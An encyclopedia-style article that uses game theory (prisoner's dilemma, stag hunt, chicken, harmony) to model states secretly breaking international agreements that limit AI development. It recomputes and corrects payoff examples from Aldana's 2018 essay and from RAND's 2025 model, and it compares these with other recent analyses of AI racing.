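# Game-theoretic models of secret defection from AI development agreements

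## What the models describe and the game theory they use

Game-theoretic models of secret defection describe what can happen when two rivals agree to limit the development of artificial intelligence and one secretly breaks the agreement. Suppose states A and B sign such an agreement. State A stops the training runs that the limit rules out, moves its researchers to other work and lets inspectors in. State B does the same wherever inspectors can look, but keeps one project running in a data centre it never declared. For a while, nobody outside State B can tell that it is cheating. If the hidden project succeeds, State B may gain a military or economic lead that State A cannot close. If it goes wrong, the damage may reach both countries.

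Detailed proposals for such limits already exist. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to cap the size of AI training runs and curb dangerous lines of research. Verification is a key part of the plan because the parties do not trust each other. With a game-theoretic model, researchers can work out, before anyone signs, when that distrust is justified and how good the verification would have to be.

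An agreement is a commitment by two or more parties to limit, slow or pause AI development. A party complies when it keeps to the limits and defects when it secretly develops AI beyond them. Doing so openly is called "open defection". When one party complies and the other defects, the outcome is called "asymmetric compliance".

### The two-by-two table

In game theory, a game consists of players, the choices open to each player, and a payoff for each player from every combination of choices. Here the players are the two states, and each has two choices. A payoff is a number for how good the player considers an outcome, taking into account everything that matters to it, including security, money, prestige and the risk of a catastrophe. In each cell below, State A's payoff comes first.

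| | State B complies | State B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **State A complies** | C, C (3, 3) | S, T (0, 4) |
| **State A defects** | T, S (4, 0) | R, R (1, 1) |

C is a state's payoff when both states comply, and R is its payoff when both race. T, for temptation, is its payoff when it alone defects and the other side does not respond. S, the "sucker's payoff", is its payoff when it alone complies. (Many textbooks instead use R for the *reward* of mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection.) The numbers in brackets are invented, and only their order matters until probabilities enter the analysis.

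If State B complies, State A gets 3 by complying and 4 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by complying and 1 by defecting. Defecting is therefore A's dominant choice, meaning it is best for A whatever B does. The table is symmetric, so the same holds for B. Both states defect and each gets 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had complied.

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. "Both comply" is not an equilibrium, because either state can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by defecting. The two cells where only one state complies are not equilibria either, because that state can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by racing too. "Both race" is the only equilibrium, since a state that stops racing alone drops from 1 to 0. An equilibrium can be bad for every party, and in this one each state gets 1 when each would get 3 if both complied.

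In the asymmetric cell where State A gets 0, it would do better by racing, but it will switch only if it knows or suspects that it is in that cell. A state whose rival cheats well may be at S for years while believing it is at C. The table captures secrecy only in that neither state sees the other's choice before making its own. A modeller has to add how long the victim stays ignorant and what it can still do when it finds out.

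### Five payoff orderings

Two comparisons determine which outcomes are stable. If C is greater than T, a state that is sure its rival will comply prefers to comply too. If R is greater than S, a state that is sure its rival will defect prefers to race as well. These comparisons, together with the ranking of C and R, give five standard games.

- In the prisoner's dilemma (T > C > R > S), defecting is dominant and the only stable outcome is that both race, though both would prefer that both comply.
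- In the stag hunt (C > T > R > S), "both comply" and "both race" are each stable, because each state wants to do what the other does.
- In chicken (T > C > S > R), the stable outcomes are the two forms of asymmetric compliance, since each state would exploit a rival that complied but would sooner fall behind than race.
- In deadlock (T > R > C > S), defecting is dominant and the only stable outcome is that both race, which both states actually prefer to an agreement that both keep.
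- In harmony (C > T and S > R), complying is dominant and the only stable outcome is that both comply.

Small changes to the payoffs in the table produce a different game. Lowering only T, from 4 to 2, turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Lowering only R, from 1 to −2, makes an open race a disaster and turns the prisoner's dilemma into chicken. Making both changes produces harmony, and lowering only C, from 3 to one half, produces deadlock. Disagreements about which game two governments are in are therefore disagreements about a few payoffs, and two analysts who agree on three of the four can still reach opposite conclusions.

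The games call for different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma a hidden project attracts even a state that trusts its rival completely, so an agreement needs some way to make cheating pay less. In a stag hunt nobody wants to cheat a faithful partner, and the danger lies in suspicion. Let p be the probability, in State A's estimate, that B complies. Complying gives A an expected payoff of pC + (1 − p)S, and defecting gives it pT + (1 − p)R. Complying is the better choice when

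p > (R − S) / [(C − T) + (R − S)].

With C = 3, T = 2, R = 1 and S = 0, State A will comply only if it thinks the other state is more likely than not to do so. If being the only one to comply is much worse, say S = −4, this threshold rises to a probability of five sixths, even though both states still like mutual compliance best. In a third equilibrium, both states randomise, each complying with exactly the threshold probability, but a small shift in either side's expectations upsets it. Inspection can help a great deal here even if no one is punished, because the obstacle is each state's lack of confidence that the other will comply.

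In Chicken, a complying state that discovers a hidden project would rather stay behind than race, because S is better than R, so its threat to resume racing is not credible. In Deadlock, the parties have no common interest in a limit, and any agreement they signed would be for show. Two states can also have different orderings, so that one would keep an agreement as long as it felt reassured and the other would cheat at the first safe opportunity.

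The phrase "coordination game" causes much confusion because it has two senses. In the narrow sense, it means a game with at least two equilibria in which the players match, such as drivers all keeping left or all keeping right. The stag hunt is a coordination game in this sense, but the prisoner's dilemma is not. In the loose sense, it means any situation in which parties would gain by acting together but find it hard to do so, which includes nearly every cooperation problem.

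Writing about AI tends to use the loose sense. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". The same month, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Common knowledge could solve most of the problem if the companies are in a stag hunt, because it raises p. It does nothing by itself in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is best at every value of p.

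### Origins in arms control

The approach comes from Cold War thinking about weapons. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control as all military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, limits it if it comes, or cuts the cost of preparing for it. Under this definition, the parties can want different futures as long as they share an interest in avoiding some outcomes. A table with C above R represents that shared interest.

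Robert Jervis's article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) explains that states that want only safety may still arm against each other, because many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Jervis used the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma to ask what would make cooperation more likely. In the letters used here, his answer was a higher C or S, a lower T or R, or a stronger expectation on each side that the other will cooperate. He gave special weight to whether attack or defence has the advantage. Where defence is easy, a state can survive being cheated for a while, so S is less bad and the state can risk cooperating. Models written for AI, starting with a payoff theory from 2018, keep this framework and change what goes into the payoffs.

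### Pacing and the US-China talks in late 2026

Until recently, limits on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, were proposed mainly by people outside the industry. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay arguing that companies must pace the development of their models, and that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within nine hours. Amodei's condition was that democracies slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because beyond that point Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. According to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026), he thinks the most feasible agreement with rival governments would be a ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing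 of models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that can develop improved versions of itself would be harder still. Game-theoretic models of secret defection concern agreements like the speed limit.

The US and Chinese governments held their own talks on AI that same month, ahead of a summit in Washington, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The summit produced a standing dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but "no major breakthroughs", according to Wu (2026) in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping urged safety coordination while Donald Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said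 they did agree that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) noted on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how that would work. None of these steps limits how far or how fast either country may develop AI, and by the start of December 2026 the two governments had announced no binding agreement that does. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

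Public statements by officials and executives fit more than one of the five games. On 8 September Bessent dismissed a pause, in remarks quoted by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His remark and Amodei's warning about Chinese projects pulling ahead both imply that R is better than S, which rules out chicken and harmony. Amodei also argues that going from extremely fast to somewhat fast gives up little strategic advantage and may add a great deal of safety. If both governments saw it that way, C would be above R, which would rule out deadlock too. That would leave the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, which differ in whether a government that knew its rival had slowed down would also slow down or would press on in secret. Bessent's remark doesn't help decide between these two games, because he assumes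 that China would not pause.

### Building a model

A modeller first sets payoffs for what a state would gain from a secret lead and what its rival would lose. The modeller then adds shared harm, the damage that unsafe development does to both parties whoever caused it. Shared harm lowers both T and S, and if it is large enough it can push T below C, which is why modellers who disagree about the danger of AI often disagree about which game applies. The modeller also has to give the two states separate payoffs, eight in total instead of four, because a leader and a laggard in AI capability have different things to gain from a pause and from cheating on one.

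Detection comes next, because a violator cares about the chance that the other side finds the project in time to respond. Finding it is of little use unless the injured state has a response that it would still want to carry out when the time comes. Time complicates both detection and response, since states choose repeatedly while hidden progress accumulates, and since an agreement may have to last for years, a problem that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes up in its Plan A. Separately, each state will sign only if it prefers the whole package, including inspections and penalties, to having no agreement. Finally, a modeller has to estimate leads, risks and detection rates from the evidence on AI progress and the record of states that broke earlier arms agreements.

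## Writing down what each side gains and loses

A modeller can use the letters C, T, R and S to sort situations into games, but still needs a way to set the payoffs. Ehrik Aldana's *A Theory of International AI Coordination*, a student essay in the Yale Review of International Studies (June 2018), bases them on how likely each state thinks AI is to turn out well or badly, and how much it thinks either result would matter.

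Aldana considers two states deciding whether to comply with an "AI Coordination Regime" that would set, monitor and enforce safety standards. Members of the regime still develop advanced AI, either together or separately under common rules, and they agree in advance how to divide the benefits. For example, the state that builds advanced AI first might keep 60% and the other 40%. A defector stays in the regime and collects its share while secretly running its own project outside the rules.

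### The payoffs in full

Each payoff is the benefit a state expects from AI minus the harm it expects. For one state, the ingredients are:

- b, what a beneficial AI would be worth to it, and h, what a harmful one would cost it
- d, its share of the agreement's benefits
- Pb(agreement) and Ph(agreement), the chances that AI developed under the agreement turns out beneficial or harmful
- Pb(own) and Ph(own), the same chances for its own unregulated project
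- Ph(rival), the chance that the rival's unregulated project turns out harmful

| Outcome for the state | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| C: both comply | d × Pb(agreement) × b | Ph(agreement) × h |
| T: it alone defects | d × Pb(agreement) × b + Pb(own) × b | [Ph(agreement) + Ph(own)] × h |
| S: it alone complies | d × Pb(agreement) × b | [Ph(agreement) + Ph(rival)] × h |
| R: both race | Pb(own) × b | [Ph(own) + Ph(rival)] × h |

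If State B cheats and State A does not, A still receives its share of whatever the agreement produces and still bears the agreement's own risk, since even careful development can go wrong. A also bears the danger from B's hidden project. B keeps its share too, gains the whole expected benefit of its private work, and runs the risk that this work harms B itself. If both states defect, nothing is left of the agreement, and each state gets the benefit of its own project while bearing the dangers of both projects.

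Aldana assumes that a catastrophe hurts both states equally, whoever caused it. Aldana also adds up the expected harm from every project under way, although two failures may not do twice the damage of one.

### Reducing the payoffs to three quantities

The same terms keep recurring in the table, so three quantities are enough to describe a state's position:

- r is the net value of the agreement to the state: d × Pb(agreement) × b − Ph(agreement) × h.
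- v is the net value of its own unregulated work: Pb(own) × b − Ph(own) × h.
- e is the harm it expects from the rival's unregulated work: Ph(rival) × h.

The four payoffs become

C = r, T = r + v, S = r − e, R = v − e.

The two comparisons that decide whether a state cheats are then:

T − C = (r + v) − r = v

R − S = (v − e) − (r − e) = v − r

If the other state complies, a state that defects gains exactly the net value of its own secret project, because it gives up none of the agreement's value. If the other state defects, a state that also defects gains v but loses r, because the agreement collapses if both states defect but not if only one does.

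The harm expected from the rival, e, drops out of both lines. The rival's project is just as dangerous to State A whether or not A has a secret project too, so the danger doesn't affect A's choice between complying and cheating. It does affect whether A wants an agreement, because C is greater than R only when r is greater than v − e. A government that becomes more afraid of its rival's project therefore has more reason to sign an agreement, but its incentive to cheat stays the same.

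*The strategy dynamics of collective systems* (Valencia-Romero and Grogan, 2024) calls T − C "greed" and R − S "fear", and divides each by the gap between the highest and lowest payoff so that it falls between −1 and 1. Only greed is positive in chicken, and only fear is positive in the stag hunt. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* uses the same two differences, undivided, along with the value of mutual cooperation, C − R. In Aldana's theory, C − R equals r − v + e, and its sign distinguishes the prisoner's dilemma from deadlock.

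If the agreement is worth something to the state (r > 0), the game depends on where v falls:

| Net value of own secret work | Defecting against a complier | Defecting against a defector | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| v < 0 | loses | loses | Harmony |
| 0 < v < r | gains | loses | Chicken |
| r < v < r + e | gains | gains | Prisoner's dilemma |
| v > r + e | gains | gains | Deadlock |

Chicken occurs in the band between zero and r, so it disappears when r is zero. In a complete pause, neither side builds anything new, so the agreement yields neither benefit nor harm in Aldana's terms, and r = 0. Any state that sees positive value in secret work is then in a prisoner's dilemma if e is greater than v, and in deadlock if e is less than v. Aldana's formulas have no term for the time a pause buys for safety research, which one could argue gives the pause a value of its own.

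The stag hunt is missing from the table. In a stag hunt, a state prefers to comply with a complier (v < 0) and to defect against a defector (v > r). Both conditions can hold only if r < v < 0, which means the agreement itself has negative value.

### Checking the published examples

Aldana illustrates each game with invented numbers. The table below recomputes the payoffs from the essay's inputs for deadlock, chicken and the stag hunt. For the prisoner's dilemma, it derives r, v and e from the published values of C, T and S, then calculates R from v and e.

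| Aldana's example | State | r | v | e | C | T | S | R | Game that results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | A | 3.2 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 7.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Prisoner's dilemma | B | 3.2 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 9.0 | 0.8 | 3.4 | Deadlock |
| Deadlock | A and B | 3.125 | 7.0 | 2.1 | 3.125 | 10.125 | 1.025 | 4.9 | Deadlock |
| Chicken | A and B | 3.6 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 4.1 | −0.9 | −4.0 | Chicken |
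| Stag hunt | A | 0.19 | −5.0 | 5.1 | 0.19 | −4.81 | −4.91 | −10.1 | Harmony |
| Stag hunt | B | 2.71 | −0.2 | 10.2 | 2.71 | 2.51 | −7.49 | −10.4 | Harmony |

In the Chicken example, both states value a beneficial AI at 10 and a harmful one at −9. Each thinks an unregulated project is equally likely to end well or badly, so v = 5 − 4.5 = 0.5. The agreement has a 90% chance of success and splits its benefits evenly, so r = 4.5 − 0.9 = 3.6. The published payoffs are all correct.

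In chicken, the stable outcomes are the two in which one state complies and the other cheats, so Aldana's conclusion that "a rational actor should expect to cooperate" doesn't follow. If p is again a state's own estimate of the probability that its rival complies, defecting changes its expected payoff by pv + (1 − p)(v − r), which simplifies to v − (1 − p)r. With these numbers, a state does better by cheating whenever p is above about 86%. More trust therefore makes a state more willing to cheat, whereas in the stag hunt of the previous section it made a state more willing to comply. In another equilibrium, both states randomise, each complying 86% of the time. Both then comply in about 74% of cases, and exactly one cheats in about 24%.

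**Deadlock.** Both states value a beneficial AI at 13 and a harmful one at −7. They give an unregulated project a 70% chance of success and the agreement 75%, with the benefits again split evenly. So r = 4.875 − 1.75 = 3.125, v = 9.1 − 2.1 = 7 and e = 2.1. The essay lists A's payoff when both comply as 3.125 but B's as 1.25, which must be a slip because the two states have identical inputs. It doesn't change the game, because R is 4.9, which is higher than either figure.

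More seriously, the example doesn't match Aldana's own reasoning. Aldana expects states in a race to skimp on safety, and therefore says that the risk of harmful AI is highest when both defect. Yet the example gives a project the same 30% chance of failure whether or not anyone is racing against it. Suppose instead that a race makes each project more likely to fail, and that the chance of success falls to match. R is then 13 − 27x, where x is each project's chance of failure in a race. At 30%, the game is a deadlock, and the two governments have no use for an agreement. At 37%, R drops to 3.01, just below C, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. At 45%, only 15 percentage points above the example's figure, R drops to 0.85, below S, and the game becomes chicken, so each government would rather be cheated than race.

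In Aldana's theory, the four prisoner's dilemma payoffs must satisfy R = T + S − 2C. For State A this gives 7.6 + 1.2 − 6.4 = 2.4, which matches the published value. For State B it gives 9 + 0.8 − 6.4 = 3.4, but the essay lists 2.6, so at least one of B's four numbers is wrong.

The error is most likely in the 2.6 given as B's payoff from racing. The other seven payoffs in the example all follow from one set of round inputs, which would make this payoff 3.4. The inputs are a benefit of 10, a harm of 4, an evenly shared agreement with an 80% chance of success, and a 60% chance of success for A's own project and 70% for B's. A would put the risk of harm from B's project at 50%, and B would put the risk from A's at 60%. These inputs also fit Aldana's description of two states that each trust their own abilities more than their rival's.

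This error would matter because 3.4 is more than the 3.2 that B gets when both comply. B would be in deadlock while A was in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would still race, but A would see this as a regrettable result that better enforcement might prevent, while B would see no point in signing.

In the stag hunt example, the states put the cost of a harmful AI at 17 and the gain from a beneficial one at 7, and the agreement gives A 30% of the benefits and B 70%. Every published payoff matches the inputs, but the game is a harmony game rather than a stag hunt, because each state does better by complying whatever the other does. If B complies, A gets 0.19 by complying and −4.81 by defecting. If B defects, A gets −4.91 by complying and −10.1 by defecting. If A complies, B gets 2.71 by complying and 2.51 by defecting. If A defects, B gets −7.49 by complying and −10.4 by defecting.

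Aldana's general description of the stag hunt has the same problem, since it calls cooperation the dominant strategy. A stag hunt has two equilibria, as *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) notes when it argues that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which it calls a "trust dilemma". Aldana's ranking of the stag hunt's outcomes is correct and gives both equilibria, and only the description and the numerical example fit a harmony game instead.

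The difference affects what a government should do. For a stag hunt, Aldana recommends negotiating and persuading the rival of one's peaceful intent before the opportunity passes, which is sensible when suspicion is the obstacle. Suspicion is not an obstacle in the numerical example, because each state would keep the agreement even if it were certain that the other was cheating. Starting a second dangerous project would only make its own position worse.

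### Why the theory has no ordinary stag hunt

Aldana writes that stag hunts are likely when the perceived harm of AI is much greater than its benefit. We can test this in the deadlock example by raising only h, the cost of a harmful AI. The states remain in deadlock until h reaches about 12, then face a prisoner's dilemma until about 30. Between about 30 and 84 they are in a stag hunt, as Aldana predicts, and above that they are in harmony.

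But the agreement stops being worth anything at h = 19.5, well below the value at which the stag hunt begins. At h = 40, for instance, C is −5.125, T is −8.025, R is −14.9 and S is −17.125. These payoffs are in the right order for a stag hunt, but even the best is worse than having no advanced AI. A complier whose rival cheats wants to defect only because a second defection would end the agreement and the risky development going on under it. Both governments would do better to build nothing, but Aldana's table doesn't include that choice.

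In Aldana's payoffs, a state that complies suffers if its rival's secret project goes wrong but loses nothing if the project succeeds. The payoffs therefore omit the usual worry about a stag hunt, in which both sides value the agreement but each fears being left behind. The essay lists each state's estimate of the chance that its rival will develop a beneficial AI as a variable, but neither estimate enters any payoff.

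Using those two estimates produces the missing game. Suppose that a complier loses an additional amount if a cheating rival succeeds, and that it can avoid this loss completely by racing. In the example that Aldana labels a stag hunt, A thinks B's project has a 70% chance of success, and B gives A's 40%. For A to prefer racing against a defector, the expected loss must be greater than 5.19, the difference between S and R, so the loss itself must be more than about 7.4. For B, the difference is 2.91 and the loss must be more than about 7.3. A loss of 7.5 to each, slightly more than the 7 that a beneficial AI is worth to them, would therefore turn the example into a true stag hunt with an agreement that both states value. US officials who say that America cannot pause because China won't are talking about this kind of loss, so a model without it leaves out their main reason for racing.

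### How the division of benefits affects cheating

Aldana asks whether the way an agreement divides its benefits could change how a state sees the game, and whether researchers should work on ways to enforce the division. A state's share, d, is part of r, and r does not appear in T − C. A larger share therefore does not reduce the temptation to cheat on a rival that complies, as long as the cheater keeps its share. This conclusion would not hold for an agreement that cut cheaters off from the benefits.

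In the chicken example, a state gains 0.5 by cheating on a complier whether it receives 10%, 50% or 90% of the benefits. Its share does affect how it would respond to a rival that cheats. With a share of d, the agreement is worth 9d − 0.9, which falls below 0.5 when d is under about 16%. A state with so little to lose would rather race than be the only one complying, so for that state the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Generous terms can also make a state willing to sign. In the "stag hunt" example, A's 30% share gives it a net gain of only 0.19, and the agreement would have a negative value for A if its share were below 27%.

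These results depend on adding the benefits of the violator's own AI to its share of the benefits from the agreement. In the deadlock example, the violator expects 4.875 from the agreement and 9.1 from its secret project. The total, 13.975, exceeds the model's value of 13 for a beneficial AI. This sum probably counts some benefits twice if a state that already has its own beneficial AI would gain little from a share in another.

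In the extreme case, a cheater would gain nothing from a second AI. If the two projects also succeed or fail independently, the temptation to cheat shrinks by Pb(own) × Pb(agreement) × d × b, the expected value of the share in the cases where it is redundant. In the deadlock example the temptation falls from 7 to about 3.6, so the state still wants to cheat. In the chicken example it falls from 0.5 to −1.75, which turns the game into harmony. The size of the share also starts to matter, because a cheater with a large share has less use for a second AI. In the chicken example, any share above about 11% would remove the temptation. The true overlap is probably partial, since a private AI could give a state military advantages that a shared one would not.

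### Beliefs in place of facts

Aldana's list has 18 variables. Apart from the two shares, each is a state's belief about a probability or the value it places on an outcome, so two governments can assign different numbers to the same project. In the "stag hunt" example, A thinks its unregulated project has a 50% chance of causing harm, while B thinks the chance is 60%.

A small difference in a state's estimate of its chances can decide whether it cheats. In that example, B thinks its project has a 70% chance of success, which makes v equal to −0.2. On Valencia-Romero and Grogan's scale, its greed is only about −0.015. If B raised its estimate to 71%, v would become 0.04 and B would gain by cheating while A complied. B would still prefer to comply if A defected, so the game would be chicken from B's side and harmony from A's. No inspector could observe the change, and B's own experts could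 hardly defend one estimate over the other.

Aldana suggests making the public and elites more aware of catastrophic risk, which might reduce the temptation to cheat. How well this would work depends on the state's initial payoffs. In the chicken example, v is 5 − 0.5h, so the temptation disappears if h, the perceived damage from a harmful AI, rises from 9 to just over 10. In the deadlock example, h would have to rise from 7 to more than 30. In both cases, the state has to become more worried about its own project. Convincing each government only that its rival was reckless would raise e without changing the temptation.

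Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make a similar argument with a much simpler model. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. They start with the payoffs they think advocates of a race assume, T = 4, C = 3, R = 2 and S = 0, which form a prisoner's dilemma. They then argue that racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, and that the winner might not come to dominate the loser, who could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centres behind it. In their revised table, T is 3 and R is 1. Cheating on a complier no longer gains anything, and slightly more doubt about the prize would push T below C and make the game a stag hunt. They ask readers to consider only the order of the numbers, which is sensible because the change from 4 to 3 reflects a judgement about how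 persuasive their arguments are rather than a measurement.

Aldana acknowledges that such numbers are hard to obtain, and doubts that even the governments could quantify their own perceptions of risk and capability. Aldana also notes that the theory has only two actors, though a third state could complicate matters, and that it leaves out repeated decisions, differences in what the parties know, and the influence of economic policy, ideology and political institutions.

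For the study of secret defection, the most serious of these gaps concerns what the parties know. Aldana assumes that both states have perfect information about each other's preferences and behaviour. The defector's project is covert in the story, but in the model its rival would know about it. State A would also know that B's estimate had moved from 70% to 71%, though in practice that estimate is one of the things B has most reason to hide.

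Beliefs can also change in response to what the other side does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that by racing, a state may convince its opponent that racing is necessary or that a mutual halt is no longer possible, even if neither was true before. In Aldana's theory, beliefs are fixed before anyone chooses. A state that discovered a hidden project would add the expected harm to its payoff, but would not revise its opinion of the rival, the agreement or its own chances in a race.

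## Deciding how harm is shared and which game results

In Aldana's theory, every extra project adds to the expected harm. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) counts the harm once, however many countries cause it. Counting it once makes an ordinary stag hunt possible, and much of the dispute over whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how the harm is counted.

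### RAND's one-shot model

Two countries each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that takes resources away from reducing risk. Here the baseline pace stands for complying with an agreement and the accelerated pace for defecting. Exactly one country will develop AGI, and four quantities set the payoffs:

- A, the payoff to the country that gets there first
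- B, the smaller payoff to the other country, which can still adopt the technology
- x, the chance (below one half) that a complying country gets there first when its rival defects
- c, the shared harm that both countries suffer if either defects, whether through misuse, loss of control or war

If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of arriving first, so C = (A + B)/2. A country that defects alone raises its chance from 0.5 to 1 − x. Arriving first instead of second is worth A − B, so the first-mover gain is

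g = (0.5 − x)(A − B).

The other payoffs are T = C + g − c, R = C − c and S = C − g − c. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, g is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, and the size of c determines which game results.

| Shared harm | C | T | R | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 6 | 6.6 | 5 | 3.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| c = 2 | 6 | 5.6 | 4 | 2.4 | Stag hunt |

A country that defects against a complier gains g but brings harm c on itself, so T − C = g − c. Against a defector it gains g without suffering any additional harm, because the other country's defection already causes the harm, so R − S = g. If g is greater than c, defecting is dominant. If g is less than c, "both comply" and "both race" are equilibria, and Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game in the narrow sense.

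They also give conditions for chicken, but these need correcting. They say it could arise if complying made a country more likely to arrive first (x above 0.5) and either arriving second was better than arriving first or c was negative. The first combination fails because the two reversals cancel out, leaving g positive. Chicken requires g to be negative and c to be even more negative, which means reckless development would have to benefit everyone. When g and c are both positive, the model can produce only the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

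### How much confidence a country needs

Let p again be a country's estimate of the probability that its rival complies. Defecting brings g whatever the rival does, and it adds the harm c only if the rival would otherwise have complied. Complying is therefore the better choice when pc is greater than g, or

p > g/c.

With c = 2, a country needs to be more than 80% confident in its rival. With c = 4 it needs 40%, and with c = 16 only 10%. With c = 1 the formula gives 160%, so no amount of confidence is enough.

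How much harm a government must expect therefore depends on whether it only has to prefer the agreement to an open race or also has to keep it. With g = 1.6, a government prefers mutual compliance to an open race at any positive c. It will keep the agreement only if c is above 1.6 when it trusts its rival completely, or above 3.2 when it thinks the rival is as likely to cheat as to comply. If it is certain that the rival is cheating, no value of c is high enough.

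A commenter drew a similar distinction in an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks) until 2040. The commenter asked what would happen if both governments obtained an algorithm efficient enough to run superintelligence in secret. Each would then have to hold back while knowing that the other could cheat unseen. The commenter called this a "significantly higher bar" than being worried enough to make the deal work up to that point.

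### When a second project adds to the harm

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more risk than one. Let k be the extra harm the second country causes. R then falls to C − c − k, so R − S becomes g − k, while T − C stays at g − c. Complying is worthwhile when pc + (1 − p)k is greater than g. The table shows the effect when g = 1.6 and c = 2.

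| Extra harm from a second defector (k) | R | S | Confidence needed to comply | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2.4 | 80% | Stag hunt |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 73% | Stag hunt |
| 1 | 3 | 2.4 | 60% | Stag hunt |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 20% | Stag hunt |
| 2 | 2 | 2.4 | None | Harmony |

In the last row the harms add up, as they do in Aldana's theory. Both comparisons then equal g − c, so a country worried enough to comply when it trusts its partner would also comply when its partner cheats. The game can therefore be a prisoner's dilemma or harmony, but not a stag hunt. If the second project does more damage than the first, for example because racing makes both sides careless, the result can be chicken. With c = 1 and k = 2, a country would cheat if its partner complied but would not join a race.

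The right value of k depends on how a catastrophe would happen. Suppose each reckless project has a 10% chance of causing the same global disaster, independently of the other. Two such projects together have a 19% chance of causing it, so the second adds nine percentage points and k is 90% of c. If the projects would fail for the same reason, such as a flaw in a safety method that both rely on, the second adds much less risk.

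A trailing project adds no danger if only the most advanced project matters. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume this in *Racing to Ruin*, which models two competing firms, though they say the model may also apply to states. Disaster strikes when the leading firm's technology crosses an unknown threshold. When the risk is low compared with the profit from going further, each firm keeps developing regardless of what its rival does. When the risk is high, each wants to stop if and only if the other stops. These are the same two games as RAND's, but in a model where the technology advances over time.

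A philosophy teacher who writes on the forum LessWrong as ikaxas reaches a similar result in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026). If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes and C is zero. A side that builds it alone either wins or dooms both sides by losing control of it. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, T, the expected payoff from building alone, falls below C once the chance of losing control passes 10%, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. The threshold is 1% if doom is 99 times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if it is only as bad as winning is good.

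In this model the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one, so the loser's AI does no harm. In a comment, ikaxas notes that harmony can arise at high levels of risk if the loser's AI could also cause doom. Suppose that doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, that losing is as bad as winning is good, and that the loser's AI is as likely to escape control and as deadly as the winner's. The stag hunt then remains only where the risk is between 10% and about 11%. Above that, a state that discovers a cheating rival does better to let the rival run the risk alone.

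An equally important assumption in RAND's model is that both countries suffer c whenever either accelerates, even if the careful country wins and builds the safer kind of AGI. If they suffered it only when an accelerating country won, a lone defector in the example would face an expected harm of 0.7c, because it wins 70% of the time. With c = 2, T would then be 6.2, which is higher than C, and the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma again. The game would be a stag hunt only once c passed about 2.3. It would become harmony once c passed about 5.3, because a country that kept to the careful pace while its rival accelerated would still have a 30% chance of making the outcome safe.

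### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that acceleration is plausibly the dominant strategy for both companies and states. If rivals hold back, a developer that accelerates may gain a decisive lead, since data, talent and network effects all favour the first to arrive. If rivals accelerate, a company that holds back may lose its market, and a state that holds back may lose its security. Yet all of them would plausibly be better off if they all held back, because a system that escapes control endangers its maker as much as anyone else, no developer can be sure of winning, and rivals may copy or steal the winner's technology.

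Secrecy strengthens the argument. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash, who points out that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. A state that has kept the agreement has nothing to retaliate with when it discovers that its rival has secretly succeeded. Ash concludes that deterrence would work only if the chance of doom were "well north of 50%". The essay also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks that even a few months' delay could leave a country permanently behind, which would make any arms control agreement very unstable.

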